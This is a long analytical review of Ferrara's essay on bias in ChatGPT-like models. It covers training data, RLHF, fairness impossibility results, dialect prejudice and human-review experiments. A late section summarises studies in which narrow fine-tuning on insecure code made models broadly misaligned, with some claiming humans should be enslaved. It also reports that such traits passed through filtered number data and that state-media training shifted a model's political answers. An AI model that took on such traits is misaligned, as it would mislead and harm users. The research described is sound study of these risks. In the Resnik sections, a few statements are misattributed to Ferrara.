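# Emilio Ferrara's "Should ChatGPT Be Biased?" (2023): its argument, the evidence on it, and its use by others

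## The essay and its account of where bias comes from

Emilio Ferrara's *Should ChatGPT be Biased?* (2023) is a review essay about bias in large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. These models learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The essay covers why they are biased, whether anyone could build an unbiased one, and what developers and users can do about the bias that remains. Ferrara is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, with posts in its engineering and communication schools. His best-known research concerns social bots, automated accounts that pass for people on social media, and the misinformation they spread.

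Ferrara posted a first draft on the preprint server arXiv on 7 April 2023, marked as submitted to the journal *Machine Learning with Applications*, and a second on 18 April. A different journal, *First Monday*, published the essay in volume 28, number 11, on 6 November, and a final version appeared on arXiv on 13 November. The essay is a literature review. Ferrara ran no experiment and tested no model, so its factual claims rest on the works he cites, and several of those on stereotypes are years older than ChatGPT.

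Ferrara's drafts date from the period after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks of the release, researchers were testing the chatbot's politics. A January 2023 preprint reported a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation". Rozado (2023), in *Danger in the Machine*, traced such leanings to training data, designers' decisions and user feedback. For Brookings' *The politics of AI*, researchers gave ChatGPT political assertions in mid-April, each in two opposite forms and in a new chat, and allowed only "Support" or "Not support" as an answer. Some answers had changed by May. All these results describe versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI has since replaced. Ferrara made little use of this work. The only study of ChatGPT's politics in his final reference list is a February 2023 paper by R. W. McGee on whether the chatbot was biased against conservatives.

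### Pretraining and human feedback

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and Ferrara's explanation of bias depends on what happens in each. Pretraining comes first. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, wrote the probability of a whole text as a product of such guesses:

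p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

This procedure does not reward fairness. Suppose the training text mostly refers to nurses as women. A model that favours "she" after "the nurse said that" will make better predictions than one that splits its guesses evenly between "she" and "he", so training will push the model towards "she".

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is meant to fix this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps.

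1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. From the rankings the team trained a second model, the reward model, which gives an answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r(x, y)*. The training fits the scores so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is σ(*r(x, A)* − *r(x, B)*), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability.
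3. The model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model to score higher. A penalty for straying too far from the model of step 1 kept it from exploiting quirks in the reward model.

Training the largest InstructGPT on the judgements of a few dozen contractors took under two per cent of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3, yet it changed the model's behaviour a great deal. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

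### What counts as bias, and its five causes

Ferrara defines bias as systematic misrepresentation, misattribution or factual distortion that favours certain groups or ideas, perpetuates stereotypes, or leads to wrong assumptions based on learned patterns. The definition covers only faults, so a consistent tendency that distorts nothing, such as answering politely, does not count as bias.

He names five contributing factors. Training data can carry bias from its source material or from the way developers select it. Algorithms can add or amplify bias by giving some features or data points more weight. Where people label data, their subjective judgements can shape what the model learns. Product design matters too: developers who build mainly for one industry or demographic may shut out other perspectives. Lastly there are policy decisions, for which his example is the guardrails that OpenAI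 and Microsoft placed on ChatGPT and Bing to limit toxic output and abuse. (The list in the abstract is slightly different. It has "model specifications" and leaves out labelling, which is a pity, because labelling is where much of the later trouble lies.)

The essay then lists six types of bias. Demographic bias is skewed behaviour towards a gender, race or other social group, and cultural bias is the repetition of cultural stereotypes. Linguistic bias favours English and a few other dominant languages. Temporal bias comes from the limited period the training text covers. Confirmation bias is the repetition of views that people sought out because they already held them, and ideological or political bias favours one political outlook.

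Ferrara's definition of bias does not quite match his list of types. A model that writes poor Quechua, or has no information about last month, has a gap in its abilities but does not necessarily misrepresent anyone. By counting such gaps as bias, Ferrara drifts towards a neutral sense of the word, which covers any consistent tendency to produce some outputs over others. His claim that some bias is unavoidable is far easier to defend in that sense than in the narrower sense of his definition.

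The other difficulty is that Ferrara lists five causes of bias but traces all six types to the training data. This is reasonable for linguistic and temporal bias, but for political bias it omits two other possible causes on his own list, the people who labelled the data and the company that wrote the policies. A left-leaning answer from ChatGPT in 2023 could have come from any of these sources, and the essay gives readers no way to tell which.

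### The training data, checked against OpenAI's papers

Ferrara's explanation of bias relies heavily on the training data, so it matters whether he describes that data correctly. He calls WebText the primary dataset for GPT-3 and its predecessors, and an "ever-growing" collection that OpenAI made by crawling the internet. He says its sources include Wikipedia, books, chat logs, and posts from Twitter, Facebook and Reddit. He adds that GPT-3 also trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages.

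WebText was much narrower than that. Radford and colleagues collected only pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, and only if the link had at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of other users' approval. They excluded Wikipedia and any links made after December 2017, which left slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes one later extension by OpenAI's researchers, which added links from January to October 2018 and brought the collection, now called WebText2, to 20.3 million documents.

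Nor was WebText the main source for GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the full mixture:

| Dataset | Share of training mix | Size in tokens | Passes during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
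| Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. The last column partly supports Ferrara. The team sampled the datasets it considered better more often, so the model saw the WebText2 pages nearly three times on average and never saw most of Common Crawl. Page for page, WebText2 counted for more than its size suggests, but it was still 22 per cent of the mix, against 60 per cent for Common Crawl. The mixture has no dataset of Facebook posts or chat logs. Some comment threads and social media posts probably came in with the crawled pages, but that is different from developers adding them to improve conversation, which is the purpose Ferrara gives.

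These errors don't damage his general argument, which depends only on people having written the text and on the text representing people unevenly. The accurate history would have supported it better. He says that bias can enter through the selection of data, and OpenAI let Reddit users' votes decide which web pages to include in WebText. Brown and colleagues then filtered Common Crawl by its similarity to reference collections they considered high quality, so one group's taste could shape the selection of much of the remaining data. Ferrara also credits the developers with removing explicit material from WebText. Radford and colleagues describe the karma threshold, the removal of duplicates and some rule-based cleaning, but no filter for explicit material. But anyone who relied on Ferrara's account to trace a particular bias to its source would start in the wrong place, among Facebook posts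 and chat logs.

OpenAI kept GPT-4's training data secret, and Ferrara guessed that its sources resembled those of GPT-3. Later evidence only partly supports this. A tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pieces, so the vocabulary holds clues about the text used to build it. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses these clues to estimate that the data behind the tokenizer shared by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was 62.6 per cent computer code, 27.3 per cent web text and 6.8 per cent books. GPT-3's mixture had no separate code dataset. The text used to build a tokenizer need not match the text used for pretraining, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a shift this large is hard to dismiss. The same method puts text in languages other than English at 3.2 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 39.0 per cent for GPT-4o, a later model,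 so developers can change at least one cause of what Ferrara calls linguistic bias.

### What the model itself contributes

Besides the data, Ferrara lists five sources of bias in the model itself. His first draft had only generalization, propagation and RLHF. In the final version, he added emergence and non-linearity and listed RLHF as "alignment".

Generalization is the ability to apply learned patterns to new inputs. It makes a language model useful, but it also extends stereotypes to situations that the training text never described. Ferrara argues that cleaning the data does not fully prevent this, because some of the pattern remains. Propagation means that the model absorbs biases from the text and repeats them. The two overlap heavily. Both explain how a skew in the data becomes a skew in the answers, so neither is an independent source of bias.

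Large models sometimes show abilities that nobody designed into them, and Ferrara argues that biases can emerge in the same way, as a model's parameters interact with biased text. If he is right, emergence would be a separate source of bias, and developers could not predict a large model's biases just by inspecting its data. He mentions stereotyping, offensive language and misinformation as possible forms but works through no actual case, so this remains a plausible hypothesis.

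Ferrara uses "non-linearity" to mean that a small bias may do massive harm in the world and a large one very little. This is a claim about the consequences of bias, so it is an odd item in a list of causes. He attributes the disproportion to complex dependencies inside the model, but the way the model is used often explains it better. Suppose a hiring tool scores applicants on a bell curve and marks one group down by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above the other group's average, applicants from the marked-down group are about 16 per cent less likely than the others to get an interview. If the cutoff admits only the top one per cent of the other group, they are about 42 per cent less likely, although the bias in the scores is the same. Ferrara suggests measuring such effects with randomized trials where ethics allow, which fits this reading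 because a trial measures what happens to people. He developed the idea further in a companion paper.

### Human feedback as cause and as cure

The fifth item, alignment, differs in kind from the others. Ferrara presents RLHF mainly as a way to reduce bias and bring models into line with human values. Elsewhere he lists annotators' subjective judgements among the causes of bias, and in discussing human oversight he warns that reviewers can introduce it too. He never connects these points to his case for RLHF. Ranking answers in RLHF is a form of annotation, so the method he recommends for reducing bias relies on one of his five causes of it.

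Ouyang and colleagues reported that their contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and that any two of them agreed on which answer was better only about 73 per cent of the time. To save money, the team had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases. OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts, came off a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees. The team did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and said that no system could match everyone's preferences at once.

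Their results on bias were also weaker than Ferrara's summary suggests. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that request the advantage disappeared. The team tested for bias with Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two sets of paired sentences on which a perfectly unbiased model would give both sentences in a pair equal probability. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on this measure. It scored worse when prompted to be respectful, apparently because the instruction widened the gap between the two probabilities, whether or not the likelier sentence was a stereotype. The measure is crude and the finding concerns one early model, but the paper, which Ferrara cites in his account of RLHF, offers little evidence that RLHF reduces bias.

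Ferrara also gets the procedure slightly wrong. He writes that OpenAI trained InstructGPT with RLHF and then fine-tuned it with PPO, but PPO is the reinforcement learning in the third step. The mistake doesn't invalidate his conclusions, but it obscures a relevant source of bias. Describing PPO as a separate final stage makes it look like a neutral refinement, when it is the step that uses the reward model to change the model's answers to fit the contractors' preferences.

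In the final version, Ferrara also asks whether someone could use the same method to misalign a model on purpose. The mathematics allows this, because the reward model learns whatever the labellers prefer. If they preferred insults, it would reward insults. Ouyang and colleagues had already found a milder form of the problem that required no hostile training. When they instructed InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size, because they had trained it to follow instructions.

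## Arguments that some bias is unavoidable, and that a biased model can be useful

In his abstract, Ferrara writes of "the inevitable persistence of some biases", and the essay gives four reasons for it: human language contains society's stereotypes, cultures disagree about what is acceptable, people disagree about what is fair, and language keeps changing. He titles this part "The inevitability of some forms of bias", but he mostly argues there that removing all bias is complex and challenging, which is a weaker claim and much easier to defend.

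### The four reasons

Ferrara's argument about language comes closest to showing that some bias is unavoidable. He argues that stereotypes are so deeply embedded in how people express themselves that it is hard to separate them from the patterns a model needs. He cites six works of social theory and linguistics, by Bourdieu, Foucault, Whorf and others, on how language shapes thought and carries power and prejudice. He does not address whether a training method could distinguish stereotypes from useful patterns, so he has shown only that separating them is hard.

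The argument from cultural disagreement has some logical force, because if two communities hold conflicting norms, a model that gives everyone the same answer will look biased to at least one of them. But a developer can build for one community, or let the answer depend on where the user is. Ferrara also counts some factual distortions as bias, and these are wrong under any community's norms.

Ferrara argues that developers would have to define fairness for each application, among stakeholders who want different definitions. Having to choose a standard is awkward, but developers can still meet the one they choose. Language also keeps changing, so the work of addressing bias never ends, but dictionary editors have the same problem and can still produce an accurate dictionary.

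### A proof he had to hand

Ferrara's reference list contains a much stronger argument that some bias is unavoidable. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proves that a risk score cannot, except in special cases, meet several reasonable standards of fairness at once. Ferrara cites it only under product design, for the claim that building for one demographic can shut out others. Later in the essay, he recommends three fairness metrics to developers without defining them or warning that they can conflict.

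Suppose a classifier flags people as likely to be arrested again. The three metrics then require the following.

- Demographic parity: the classifier flags the same share of each group.
- Equal opportunity: it catches the same share of the true cases in each group.
- Equalized odds: it meets equal opportunity and also has the same false-alarm rate in each group, meaning the share of people who are *not* true cases but whom it flags anyway.

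The example below follows a 2017 paper by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova. The two groups differ in their base rate, the share of people who are true cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| True cases (base rate) | 50 (50%) | 20 (20%) |
| True cases the classifier catches | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| All flags | 50 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
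| False alarms | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The classifier meets equal opportunity, and a flag means the same thing in both groups. Yet an innocent member of group A is four times as likely to get one. The arithmetic forces this result:

false-alarm rate = catch rate × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision]

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If the catch rate and precision are equal across groups but the base rates differ, the false-alarm rates must also differ, unless the classifier raises no false alarms or catches nobody. Raising group B's false-alarm rate to 20 per cent would mean flagging 16 innocent people in that group, and only half of its flags would then be correct.

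Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. The share of a group that the classifier flags is catch rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate). When base rates differ between groups, both can hold only if the catch rate equals the false-alarm rate, in which case flagging is no better than chance at identifying true cases.

A famous case of this dispute is COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Waters and Honenberger (2025) write in *AI biases as asymmetries* that COMPAS was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants but more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend. They advise choosing the fairness metric to suit the use: demographic parity for handing out stimulus payments, equal error rates for loans or pre-trial release, and equal predictive accuracy for advertising, where mistakes do little harm.

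The proof goes further than Ferrara's remark that fairness is subjective, because it shows that even people who accept all of these standards must give one up. It does not prove that a model must misrepresent anyone. In the example, a flag is equally reliable for both groups, so the gap in false alarms is a bias in the neutral sense. Whether the gap is also unfair depends on what the flag is for.

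### From classifiers to open-ended text

The proof applies only when there is a yes-or-no decision, a true answer to compare it with, and a count of each group's members. The survey *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that group metrics generally rely on such labels and counts, which text generation does not supply. A story about a nurse, for example, has no true answer to compare it with, so it cannot be counted as a false alarm. But if an employer asks the same chatbot which of 200 applicants to interview, the chatbot is acting as a classifier and the proof applies in full.

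Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, make the larger claim that a general-purpose model cannot be fair even by a single metric. A common approach to fairness, withholding attributes such as gender or nationality from the model, fails with running text. In their example sentence, Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on her trip to South America. Deleting "Portugal" breaks the sentence, and replacing it with "a country" loses the hint that she went to Brazil. Removing information about gender might help a lender but hurt a doctor, who needs to know whether a patient is pregnant.

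A group metric also needs a population to measure. A court can test a tool on defendants in its own district, but a chatbot serves nearly everyone, and Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 result that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the populations it might be used on. Their title is stronger than their argument. They concede that they did not develop the argument mathematically and that new frameworks might overcome it. They make a good case that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as fair in all its uses. This leaves open whether a developer can make a model fair in one particular use, and they recommend testing models in particular uses.

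### Resnik's three statements about nurses

The best-developed argument about text itself is a position paper by Philip Resnik, a computational linguist at the University of Maryland. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, holds that harmful bias follows from the way developers build these models, so that no later repair can remove it. He begins with three statements about nurses, all statistically true in America today:

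- Nurses work in healthcare.
- Nurses tend to wear blue at work.
- Nurses tend to wear dresses to formal events.

Working in healthcare is part of what "nurse" means. The association between nurses and blue clothing isn't part of the meaning, but nobody minds if a person or a program uses it to guess who is a nurse. The association with dresses isn't part of the meaning either, but a party guest who assumes that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit has behaved badly, even if the assumption is statistically correct.

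"Nurse" appears near "hospital" far more than near "theatre" because of what the word means, and it appears with "she" and "her" because of how society distributes jobs. Both patterns appear in the training data as word frequencies, and training the model to predict the next word rewards it for learning both. Resnik concludes that the model has no basis for distinguishing definitions, harmless regularities and stereotypes from one another.

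Deleting the offending sentences would not solve this, because models also learn indirect connections. *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae rarely appear together, but a model can link them because each often appears with "outnumbered". A stereotype can survive in the same way, through a long chain of associations that are each harmless on their own.

He argues that RLHF cannot fix the problem, because it only replaces the poorly understood biases of many writers with those of a few raters. Norms also change, sometimes faster than developers release models. During the Depression, Americans stigmatized people who wore glasses, and #MeToo changed norms about disclosing harassment within days or weeks, while model releases are months apart. This is a stronger case for Ferrara's point about changing language than Ferrara made himself.

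Resnik puts most weight on the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. In simplified form, RLHF maximizes

reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers need the penalty to protect everything else the model learned, so they cannot push hard against stereotypes. He cites Hofmann and colleagues, who found covert prejudice beneath a model's polite answers, and Betley and colleagues, whose fine-tuning on malicious code made models give harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

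The penalty is weaker evidence than he suggests. It limits how far the answers drift overall, so a developer can still change a narrow set of answers a great deal while adding little to the total penalty. In InstructGPT, moreover, the starting point was already a fine-tuned model.

### His measure of bias

Resnik separates neutral bias from harmful bias more carefully than Ferrara does, and gives a formula for each. For a system that takes an input *a* and gives an output *o*, he defines neutral bias as

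B = 1 ÷ D( P(o | a) ‖ P(o) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the system's outputs for a given input with its outputs overall. A judge whose sentences don't depend on the evidence has a divergence of zero and therefore infinite bias.

To measure harmful bias, Ferrara compares the system's outputs when it uses everything in the input with its outputs when it lacks information it ought not to use, such as gender. He again takes one over the divergence, so the score falls as the outputs differ more, when it should rise. Suppose a lender's system approves an applicant with probability 0.5 without her gender and 0.9 with it. The divergence is 0.37, so the formula gives a harmful bias of about 2.7. If adding her gender raises the probability only to 0.55, the divergence is 0.005 and the harmful bias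 is about 200. Using the divergence itself would fix the problem. Nobody should apply the formula as printed, but the error does not affect his main argument, where he never uses the number.

### Objections and replies

Resnik printed objections from reviewers and colleagues with his replies. The most important objection is that models might learn the distinctions between his three statements from text alone. He admits he has no proof that they don't, but he puts the burden of proof on his critics. He does not accept a model's good answers as evidence, since a model can answer well and still be biased internally.

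The objection is stronger than his reply. People write about nurses, and they also write about stereotypes of nurses. "Male nurse" is a common phrase, while "a nurse who has nothing to do with healthcare" is nearly a contradiction and therefore rare. Many people also complain in writing about the assumption that a woman in a hospital must be a nurse. So the distinctions do affect how often phrases appear, and a good enough model could learn them. But he is still right that next-word training doesn't push a model to act on the distinctions, because it rewards predicting a stereotype wherever people would have written one.

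Another objection was that nobody has shown these biases do harm outside the laboratory. Resnik looked for systematic studies of real-world harm and found surprisingly few. He replies that signs of harm in laboratory tests are often enough to delay or stop a new drug. He also responds to the objection that people are biased too, arguing that society has long experience of recognizing and countering human prejudice but almost none with hidden prejudice in models.

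Some critics found Ferrara's thesis too obvious to need arguing, since no human or machine has a "view from nowhere". He sympathizes, and says developers should therefore state and defend their values openly. When asked what evidence would change his mind, he says that tests should not settle the matter without an understanding of how the model works. That standard is reasonable for a safety engineer, but it makes his thesis hard to refute.

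He does not think bias is inevitable in every machine that learns from language. His conclusion assumes one general-purpose model trained only on a huge, largely unselected body of human text, and he accepts that it might change under other conditions. He suggests models that store a word's stable meaning separately from what people convey with it in context. A rule could then limit certain inferences to the stable meaning, which for "nurse" includes nothing about gender. He offers this as a direction for research, with no working system, and accepts that such models might be less useful for a time. His proposal treats bias as a result of the model's design, whereas Ferrara's appeal to human language would leave little room to avoid it.

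### Useful despite its bias

Ferrara argues that some bias will remain, but that a biased model can still be useful in limited contexts. He makes three points in support, the simplest being that users who know about a bias can allow for it. That works for a thermometer that always reads two degrees high, but a chatbot's user sees one answer at a time and rarely knows the direction of its bias, let alone the size. The bias also often harms someone other than the user. When a recruiter uses a biased model, for example, warning the recruiter does little for the applicant. Ferrara proposes transparency from developers, training for users and continuous monitoring, all of which depend on somebody having measured the bias first.

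He also suggests that a model that reflects society can reveal inequalities whose root causes need to be addressed. A good example from his references is a study by Garg and colleagues that used word associations to trace a century of gender and ethnic stereotypes, though he cites it under political bias. Such research needs the stereotypes left in the model because they are what it measures. However, a model can reflect society only as well as its training text does, and Reddit users' votes helped to choose some of GPT-3's training text. Waters and Honenberger sensibly add that a bias that helps a model describe the world should not influence the decisions people make with it.

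Lastly, Ferrara allows that in limited cases a model's bias may suit a specific application, if experts have weighed the risks. He gives no example, but one might be a model that a hospital has tuned to prefer clinical language, a preference that would be a nuisance elsewhere.

Ferrara argues that models with biases can be useful, but he still urges developers to reduce those biases and does not argue that bias is desirable. He never answers the question in his title with a yes or a no.

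"Desirable bias" would in any case fit badly with Ferrara's definition of bias as systematic misrepresentation or distortion. A desirable bias would then be a desirable distortion, and the hospital's model distorts nothing. The phrase makes sense only if "bias" is meant neutrally, which is how Waters and Honenberger explicitly use the word. Following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, they define bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that matters in the context, so a coin that favours heads is biased even though no one has been wronged.

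Bias in that sense is unavoidable. Any set of examples fits countless general rules, so a program that learns must prefer some rules to others or it can't predict new cases. Tom Mitchell made this argument about machine learning in 1980. But it doesn't support any particular bias, and Waters and Honenberger point out that at least one of the rules that fit the examples will get every new case wrong. They count a bias as unacceptable if it makes a system inaccurate, treats people unfairly or breaks a valid standard of reasoning, and even then they would weigh it against the alternatives. The argument also doesn't show that some stereotyping is inevitable, because stereotyping is bias in a different sense.

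### When different treatment is right

The neutral sense of bias also includes differences that people want. Waters and Honenberger argue that a hospital should treat people unequally by giving more resources to patients at higher risk. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to language models. They cite two cases in which a model ignored a real difference. Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazis, and Claude stated that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

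They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. They then wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Their "difference awareness" score is the share of the first half that a model gets right. A second score, "contextual awareness", falls when the model distinguishes between groups it should have treated alike.

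Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o had nearly perfect scores on two popular older benchmarks but rarely scored above 0.75 on either measure. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to be unbiased made difference awareness worse in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would deny it when told to be unbiased.

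Half of the question sets test values, and their answer keys reflect one side of contested questions. In one set, the correct answer is to favour extra efforts to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented, which many Americans oppose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to pick the sets whose values they share. The questions are also multiple-choice and largely American, and the models date from 2024.

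Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four sets about values. They suspected that models can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. So they first asked each model whether the case called for equal or different treatment, and then asked for an answer. This gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 pairings of model and question set.

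A model can inflate that score by distinguishing between groups everywhere. In the first step, "different" was the right answer half the time, but Llama-3-8B chose it in at least 98.9 per cent of cases on every set. GPT-5.6-Luna chose it for 96.7 per cent of the affirmative action questions and 10.6 per cent of the cultural appropriation questions. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct label themselves, the final answers improved on two of the sets and barely changed on the other two.

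## Experiments and audits that test its claims about causes and remedies

Ferrara proposes many remedies. He says developers should audit their models regularly, retrain them on curated data, apply fairness metrics, use debiasing algorithms (for example, giving some training examples more weight than others) and build diverse teams. People should review a model's output and be able to overrule it. Users should be able to customize a model's behaviour, and companies should be open about their data, their methods and the biases they expect. He doesn't rank these remedies or estimate how much bias each would remove, though he allows that human involvement may not remove all of it. Later experiments have tested some of these remedies and his claims about where bias comes from.

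### Adding and removing training data

The cleanest test of the claim that bias comes from training data is a 2026 study of political bias by Waight, Yang and colleagues, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They gave Meta's open-weight model Llama-2-13b additional pretraining on news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, then asked the original and retrained models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government of the two answers nearly 80 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the training had made no difference. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

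Real training data contains far more of this material. In CulturaX, an open collection of web text, the team matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of those in Chinese, to state-coordinated media. The share was 24 per cent among Chinese documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The experiment may still overstate the effect on commercial models, because the team trained its model on the state media last, with no later data to dilute the influence.

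If adding a few thousand documents can shift a model, removing some might shift it back, although Waight and colleagues did not test this. In the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine-learning specialist at Esade Business School, suggested that developers could do a version of this by no longer treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent sources.

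Filtering can also create bias. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), developers' filters for training text remove a disproportionate amount of African American Language, which makes up as little as 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in major datasets. So whether curating data reduces bias depends on what the curator removes.

### Human feedback and dialect

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found that human feedback reduced only bias that is easy to see.

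They started with 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. To measure covert bias, they put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says [the tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability each model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race, so any difference within a pair had to come from the dialect. To measure overt bias, they asked the same models about African Americans directly. They then scored each model's five strongest associations from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

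| | Asked about African Americans directly | Given only the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, trained without human feedback | −0.22 | −1.15 |
| GPT-3.5, trained with human feedback | 1.05 | −1.03 |

The overt stereotypes improved a great deal, while the small change in the covert ones could easily be due to chance. GPT-3.5 associated African Americans with words like "brilliant" and "passionate" when asked directly, but chose "lazy" and "aggressive" when given only the dialect. Human feedback widened the gap between overt and covert bias, as the paper's abstract stresses, by improving the overt answers. There is no good evidence that it made the covert ones worse.

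The covert associations also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1 per cent of the others. When the crime was first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 and 22.8 per cent of cases, respectively. No court works like this, so the gaps between the groups matter more than the rates. Using larger models did not help, because they showed more covert prejudice than smaller ones, though less overt prejudice.

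GPT-3.5 may have differed from GPT-3 in more than its human feedback, and both models are now outdated. More recently, *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested the reward models used in RLHF for bias against African American Language. Summarising this kind of research, *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that reward models were on average 4 per cent less accurate on such text, often scored it lower, and steered conversations towards the English of white Americans. It concludes that models with safety training still carry biases against dialects from every stage of their development. Biased reward models are a good reason to expect the problem in newer chatbots, but repeating the 2024 test on those chatbots would provide stronger evidence.

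### Making a model worse

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that bears on Ferrara's question about deliberate misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they fine-tuned models on examples of computer code with security holes. The models then produced misaligned responses on subjects unrelated to code, and some generated claims that humans should be enslaved. The training used no human rankings or reward model, so the experiment does not show that RLHF would have the same effect. The team did not intend the misalignment to be so broad and was surprised by it.

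The control conditions are more relevant to Ferrara's remedies. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational. So similar code could harm a model in one setting but not in another. A curator who checks training examples one at a time for bad content could easily miss the difference.

A follow-up, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, makes curation look harder still by showing that a seemingly harmless dataset can pass on a bad trait. Researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on the insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666 or 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder), but training on the rest could still make a model misaligned.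 The result may not carry over to filtering human text for prejudice, because the trait was not a social stereotype and the data came from another model.

### People with the power to overrule

Human review appears in Ferrara's essay more often than any other remedy. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested it in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) with 528 Americans recruited online to screen applicants for 16 jobs. Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Names and club memberships signalled race, and all the candidates were men.

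Participants first chose without help and then saw recommendations from a simulated AI. Because they had to choose three people, their selections nearly always had a majority of one race. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or computer systems analyst, the estimated chance of a white majority was as follows.

| AI recommendations | Chance of choosing more white candidates |
|---|---|
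| None | 49% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% |
| White candidates only | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 25% |
| Non-white candidates only | 9% |

With moderate bias, which the team based on the behaviour of three real language models, people picked white candidates at almost exactly the rate the AI recommended them. They resisted extreme bias a little, but still followed it about 90 per cent of the time for high-status jobs and about 85 per cent for low-status ones. Every participant had complete power to overrule the AI, which Ferrara treats as a safeguard, but it did very little to counter the bias.

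Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were still much less likely to favour white candidates when it recommended only non-white ones for high-status jobs. Those who said the recommendations were unimportant largely ignored extreme bias that matched common stereotypes, and their choices moved by only 4 percentage points on average. When the bias ran against the stereotypes, their choices moved by 49 points. They may have recognized the bias only when it matched the stereotypes.

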